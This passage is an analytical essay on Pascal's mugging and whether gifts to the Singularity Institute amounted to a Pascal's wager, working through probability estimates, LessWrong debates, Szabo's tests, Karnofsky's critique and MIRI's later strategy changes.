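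Dmytry's reassurance about AI does worse under the rule for accepting arguments. A reader can't check what an unfamiliar machine would believe about its makers, or whether the makers might be testing for something else, such as efficiency, and wouldn't expect to notice a mistake about either. Dmytry called the argument "not very rigorous" and added that nobody would have anything better until AI was very close. A critic of the institute's reasoning can't consistently take much comfort from such an argument. This inconsistency weakens the reassurance but doesn't undermine the rule.

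### Planning for one's own mistakes

Someone who expects to misjudge small probabilities can decide in advance how to correct for it. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell worked out how much this helps, using a dialogue that continues Nick Bostrom's version of the mugging. Pascal has given away his wallet, worth one unit of utility, for a 10^-16 chance of 10^18 happy days, and considers this a good trade because the expected gain is 100 units. His friend Arnauld asks how he will handle the next mugger.

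In their first model, half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^-20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so the true average is about 5 × 10^-17 whatever he guesses. The next mugger offers what would be a 50 percent profit if Pascal's estimate were right. If Pascal guesses the higher figure, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 days, which are really worth 0.75 units, and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower figure, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10^20 days, which are worth over 7,500 units, and he should plan to accept. Allowing for error therefore protects Pascal only from the mugger who seems more honest.

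Arnauld then tries a smoother model, in which true probabilities center on 10^-16 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three. Russell has Arnauld conclude that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225, which would lead him to refuse a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one. That divisor looks too large. Averaging over the stated distributions gives a true probability of about 2.6 × 10^-12, because rare cases of much greater honesty pull the average up, so Pascal should not discount this estimate. He should, however, divide an estimate of 10^-10 by about 9.

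The discount is finite on either calculation, so a mugger who learns its size can raise the offer to match, just as the mugger who refuses to simulate an amoeba can add an arrow. Arnauld distinguishes this case from that of donors trying to estimate how much good a speculative project would do. Nobody raises the stakes in response to these donors' doubts, so if they tend to overestimate small chances, even a modest correction may change where the money should go.

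## Whether the argument applies to donating to the Singularity Institute

Donors to the Singularity Institute had more evidence than the mugger's victim, because anyone can examine a charity's staff, accounts and history. In *[LINK] Nick Szabo* (2012), a thread about Szabo's essay on "Pascal's scams", LessWrong users argued over what the institute's history implied.

### Szabo's tests

Szabo saw three problems with movements that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable outcomes. According to the extract in *Probability* (2013), one problem is that people with poor evidence can't tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 1-in-a-billion chance. He used James Franklin's term "low-weight probabilities" for estimates that a little more evidence would change substantially. He wrote that new evidence is as likely to divide such an estimate by some factor as to multiply it by the same factor, and that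 human bias makes a decrease more likely than an increase.

Even odds would be inconsistent, though. If an estimate of 1 in 1,000 is equally likely to become 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, it should already have been the average of those, about 1 in 200. For 1 in 1,000 to be right, the estimate must be ten times as likely to fall as to rise. Szabo was therefore right that a poorly supported estimate will probably shrink, even without any bias, but the occasional rise is large enough to leave the expected value unchanged.

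Poor evidence does make it more valuable to investigate before paying. Suppose pursuing a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion costs $500,000. Going ahead at once has an expected profit of $500,000. Someone who could first learn whether the estimate will rise or fall, and who paid only after a rise, would have an expected profit of about $864,000, so the information is worth up to $364,000.

Szabo's other two tests fit this reasoning. They are whether people can simulate or try out solutions, and whether observations can improve the estimate of the odds. In the thread, he used the example of asteroids, which pass both tests, and he approved of spending most of the money on looking for them. Another commenter said that a search costing roughly $100 million had found over 90 percent of the large ones, which strike about once every hundred million years. That is about a one-in-a-million chance per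 century, far below anything the institute's supporters claimed for AI, so Szabo was not objecting to small probabilities as such.

Szabo thought that most futuristic threats fail the tests. He argued that people can imagine a robot apocalypse in a "near-infinity" of ways, and that those who warn of one seldom propose observations that would narrow the possibilities down. He also doubted the danger itself, because he thought specialized algorithms generally outperform general ones, and he expected computers to cause harm one specialized task at a time. A commenter replied that a general AI could choose or invent specialized algorithms as it needed them, and asked why humans exist if specialization always wins. Szabo said he was not highly confident in his view, but was far more confident in it than in the opposite one. General-purpose language models now handle translation, programming and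 many other tasks that once needed separate systems. This weakens his case for doubting the danger, but has no bearing on whether a small charity could reduce it.

### The case against the gift

The institute's critics in the thread could grant that AI was dangerous. Their case went as follows:

- A probability with no evidence behind it is still a guess after someone has argued it up to a respectable size, and staking money on it because the payoff is huge is still a Pascal's wager.
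- Even if AI threatens humanity, this group very probably cannot change the outcome.
- A gift to the group therefore rests on a small chance of an enormous benefit.

Two accounts, private_messaging and JaneQ, argued this position against gwern, and other users attributed both to Dmytry. The opening statement appears to be private_messaging's, since JaneQ seems to have defended it in the third person. The two never disagreed, so "the critic" can refer to either.

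The claim about guesses was a reply to a commenter who said that the institute did not ask for money on Pascalian grounds. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky and other staff had rejected such grounds and had argued instead that the risks were "quite probable". Someone replied that Yudkowsky was refusing to name either a probability or a time scale. The critic also argued that people who know nothing about a question drift towards even odds once they hear two alternatives, then call the vague feeling a probability. On this view, someone who has talked himself into thinking that God probably exists is still making Pascal's wager.

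The critic was right that stating a number doesn't support it. But a donor who wrongly believes in a 30 percent chance has made a factual mistake. The remedy is a better estimate, and calling the mistake a wager doesn't help. Another commenter described the worry more accurately, saying that a charity can argue for a high probability without convincing the listener, who may still face a tiny probability and a huge stake.

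The argument depends mostly on the claim that the group can't change the outcome. One commenter thought that if the world ignored such groups and refused them the donations they wanted for hiring competent researchers, the risk would increase by a minuscule amount at most. On this view, a donation matters only if the institute succeeds where everyone else fails. The commenter compared this to a basket in which all the good-looking eggs are rotten and one rotten-looking egg is fresh. Another participant said the quantity to estimate is the probability of a hostile AI if the institute has little money minus the probability if it has a lot.

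A defender answered that we can be sure a perpetual motion machine will fail because it would violate known laws of physics. Nobody had comparable knowledge about Friendly AI, which might be impossibly difficult or might be solvable with standard mathematics. This is a good reply to anyone who puts the chance of success near zero, but it gives no reason to think the chance is high.

### gwern's replies

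The critic claimed that throughout history, the first people to take money for a cure had always been deluded or dishonest. gwern replied that the first group to tackle a problem sometimes succeeds, and that several groups often succeed at once. JaneQ, if the attribution is right, answered that the claim concerned the first people to *take money*, and cited harmful early medicine and shamans who sold curses as weapons. The same comment admitted that the first to attempt a nuclear bomb had succeeded, but avoided the counterexample by counting the shamans as the first to attempt weapons of mass destruction in general. The claim needs too much adjustment to be a law of history. At most, early sellers rarely succeed, and nobody in the exchange counted cases. Even 1,000 failures without a success would lower the estimated chance of success only to about 1 in 1,000 by Laplace's rule of succession,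 which gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures.

gwern called the dispute "reference class tennis", since each side could pick a group of past cases to suit its conclusion. The critic's answer was that everyone starts in a broad class, here "people with grand promises", and has to earn a place in a narrower one. Nobody counts as having an IQ of at least 150 without passing a test that has very few false positives. The arithmetic supports this. About 1 person in 2,300 has such an IQ, so if a test passes all of them and 1 percent of everyone else, only about 4 percent of those who pass really belong. Strong claims of ability do need strong evidence.

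But the rule doesn't determine which broad class to start from. Another commenter placed the institute with the nuclear activists of the 1930s, the environmentalists of the 1950s and the nanotechnology activists of the 1970s, whom the commenter viewed mostly favorably. gwern also asked how the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who shared many of the concerns, could belong with magicians. The critic moved them to the class of philosophers, whose arguments supposedly chain together half a dozen guesses, each with a 1-in-100 chance of being right, for a combined chance of 10^-12. That figure is as falsely precise as anything the critic complained about, because it assumes that the guesses are independent and that the conclusion fails if any one of them does.

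The critic also attributed the institute's confidence to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly on a test tend to overestimate how well they did. gwern objected that the effect is narrow and disputed, and that even mediocre performers fall outside it. gwern's position was stronger, because the effect concerns people whose scores are known, and nobody had scored the institute. The diagnosis therefore assumed the incompetence it was supposed to explain. The critic's remark about feedback was more useful. Proving theorems tests a person's reasoning, and the institute had few results of that kind. This supports the weaker charge that the institute's ability was unproven, rather than the charge that it was incompetent.

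In the last exchange, the critic argued that a lack of other groups working on the problem was evidence against the cause, but that the existence of such groups would make the institute unnecessary. gwern replied that if either situation leads to the same conclusion, neither is relevant. The critic answered that "alternatives" had two meanings: people who could have worked on AI risk but chose not to, and people already doing the institute's kind of work.

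Invented figures show what each side had right. Suppose that with many rivals there is a 50 percent chance that the problem is worth working on and, if it is, a 1 percent chance that the institute makes the difference. With no rivals, the chances are 5 percent and 10 percent. The product is 0.5 percent in both cases, so the critic could consistently call the chance low either way. But then the estimate was already 0.5 percent before anyone counted the rivals, and the count gives no reason to change it. If one result would lower the estimate, the other has to raise it.

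### From the chance of disaster to one gift

The most direct reply to the comparison is that supporters thought the probabilities were large. In 2011 Jaan Tallinn put his own chance of dying in a disaster caused by artificial general intelligence in double digits. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* recounts that when Enrico Fermi called a 10 percent chance of a fission chain reaction remote, the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if we may die of it. The essay also questions where Fermi got the 10 percent, which is a fair question about Tallinn's figure too. Tallinn's estimate also covers only the disaster, and a donor needs to know the chance that a gift prevents it as well.

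In *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, a commenter gave a chain of estimates that bridges part of the gap. The last two steps are a 40 percent chance that humanity manages to build safeguards and a 30 percent chance that current work is the reason, which brings the final estimate to 7 percent. The commenter didn't necessarily agree with this result, but said it was not a Pascal's wager "on its face".

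That 7 percent covers all current work. The institute told GiveWell (2011) that it spent around $500,000 a year, which would come to $10 million over twenty years. If the institute deserves all the credit and every dollar counts equally, both generous assumptions, a $1,000 gift funds 1/10,000 of the work and has a 7-in-a-million chance of averting the disaster. With 7 billion people alive, that is 49,000 lives saved in expectation. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely guard or insure against one-in-a-million risks, so acting on a chance this small is not unusual.

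If we replace the 30 percent with a figure that reflects the critic's low opinion of the institute, say one in a million, the same gift is worth about 0.16 lives. That is less than the 0.33 lives it would buy from a charity that saves one life for every $3,000. The two gifts break even when the chance that the institute makes the difference is about 2 in a million. A donor who goes by expected value should therefore give to the institute if the chance is higher than that, even if the institute is "very probably" useless. By Laplace's rule, it would take a record of about 500,000 straight failures to support a chance as low as 2 in a million. The critic's examples are far fewer than that, but a donor has no better evidence that the chance is above 2 in a million by any particular margin. Szabo's complaint about the difficulty of telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion applies to both sides.

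A commenter in the Szabo thread argued that if future generations make it enormously valuable to prevent extinction by AI, they do the same for extinction by asteroid, so the two efforts should be compared by their chance of preventing extinction per dollar. The asteroid search had cost $100 million to deal with 90 percent of a one-in-a-million risk over the next century. That is about $16,000 per expected life saved, if people can deflect whatever they find. The institute would cost about $6,000 per expected life saved, even at the critic's probability of one in a million. But that lower estimate rests entirely on made-up figures, while astronomers can check most of the figures behind the asteroid estimate.

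Made-up figures also tend to overstate the value of the option people choose. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* explains this effect, called the optimizer's curse. People choose the option that looks best, which is often one they have overestimated, and the error is likely to be larger for more speculative options. Donors should therefore lower their estimate of the institute's value, though nobody in these debates worked out by how much.

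A possibility of harm would matter more than any discount. Commenting on a GiveWell post (2010), Ian Turner asked what would happen if a charity meant to reduce existential risk ended life instead. If a gift has a 10-in-a-million chance of preventing disaster and a 9-in-a-million chance of causing one, the net chance of preventing disaster is only 1 in a million. If the figures are reversed, the expected effect is harmful, and larger stakes make it worse. The critic could have used this argument without defending an extremely small probability, but would have needed evidence of how the institute's work might cause harm.

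### Karnofsky's narrower objection

Karnofsky reached a similar practical conclusion in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* by assessing the organization. Two of his objections came up repeatedly in the Szabo thread: that the institute resisted feedback, and that its staff and supporters believed they were more rational than others without compelling evidence. One commenter added that it had operated for ten years and spent its first $2 million without an accountant. This is good evidence about how carefully the institute would handle a gift but much weaker evidence about whether it was right about AI.

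Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially those about past organizational competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this significantly in the institute's favor and raised his estimate of the chance that it would fix the problems. Muehlhauser commented under the post that the institute was making comprehensive changes, and maintained in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that the institute was an important target for optimal philanthropy. Better management and published answers could win Karnofsky over, but the critic's demand for results was harder to meet, because a group trying to prevent a disaster decades away might have none to show until it was too late.

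### After 2012

One defender in the Szabo thread doubted that the institute had a great chance of solving the problem itself, but expected more capable organizations to take it up once the message spread. Such organizations have since done so. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. This agreement bears on whether the risk is real. It doesn't establish a probability, but it is now hard to treat the danger as one that only people paid to warn about it could see.

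How much influence the institute had depends on what would have happened without it. The commenter who discussed the 7 percent thought it hard to overstate how far the problem had been from anyone's agenda twenty years earlier. A commenter in the Szabo thread had called the message an easy insight for anyone who had watched *Terminator*. Even if the institute's research failed, early donors bought something valuable if the institute brought the concern forward by some years, but not if the laboratories would have reached it on their own by the same date.

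The critic also argued that if the problem is easy, humanity will survive without the institute. *Success without dignity* gives this some support, because it argues that there is a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the risk hardly grow and produce no surprising insights. But that scenario assumes those groups keep their existing size and influence, so it doesn't describe a world in which nobody had funded them.

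The institute's later conduct fits poorly with the idea that its people could not notice their own mistakes. In *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky recalls sharply changing its public mission twice, first in 2001, when he realized that alignment, the work of making an AI's goals fit what people want, might be necessary, and told the institute's main financial supporter. In 2020 MIRI reported that its leaders judged the research programme it had begun in 2017 to have largely failed. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time.

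These admissions support the critic's forecast that the group would not solve the problem. But they are weak evidence of how likely success was in 2012, since a project usually fails whether its chance of success is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. The programme that MIRI judged a failure also began five years after the argument over Szabo's essay, so its failure is only indirect evidence of what a gift in 2012 could have achieved.
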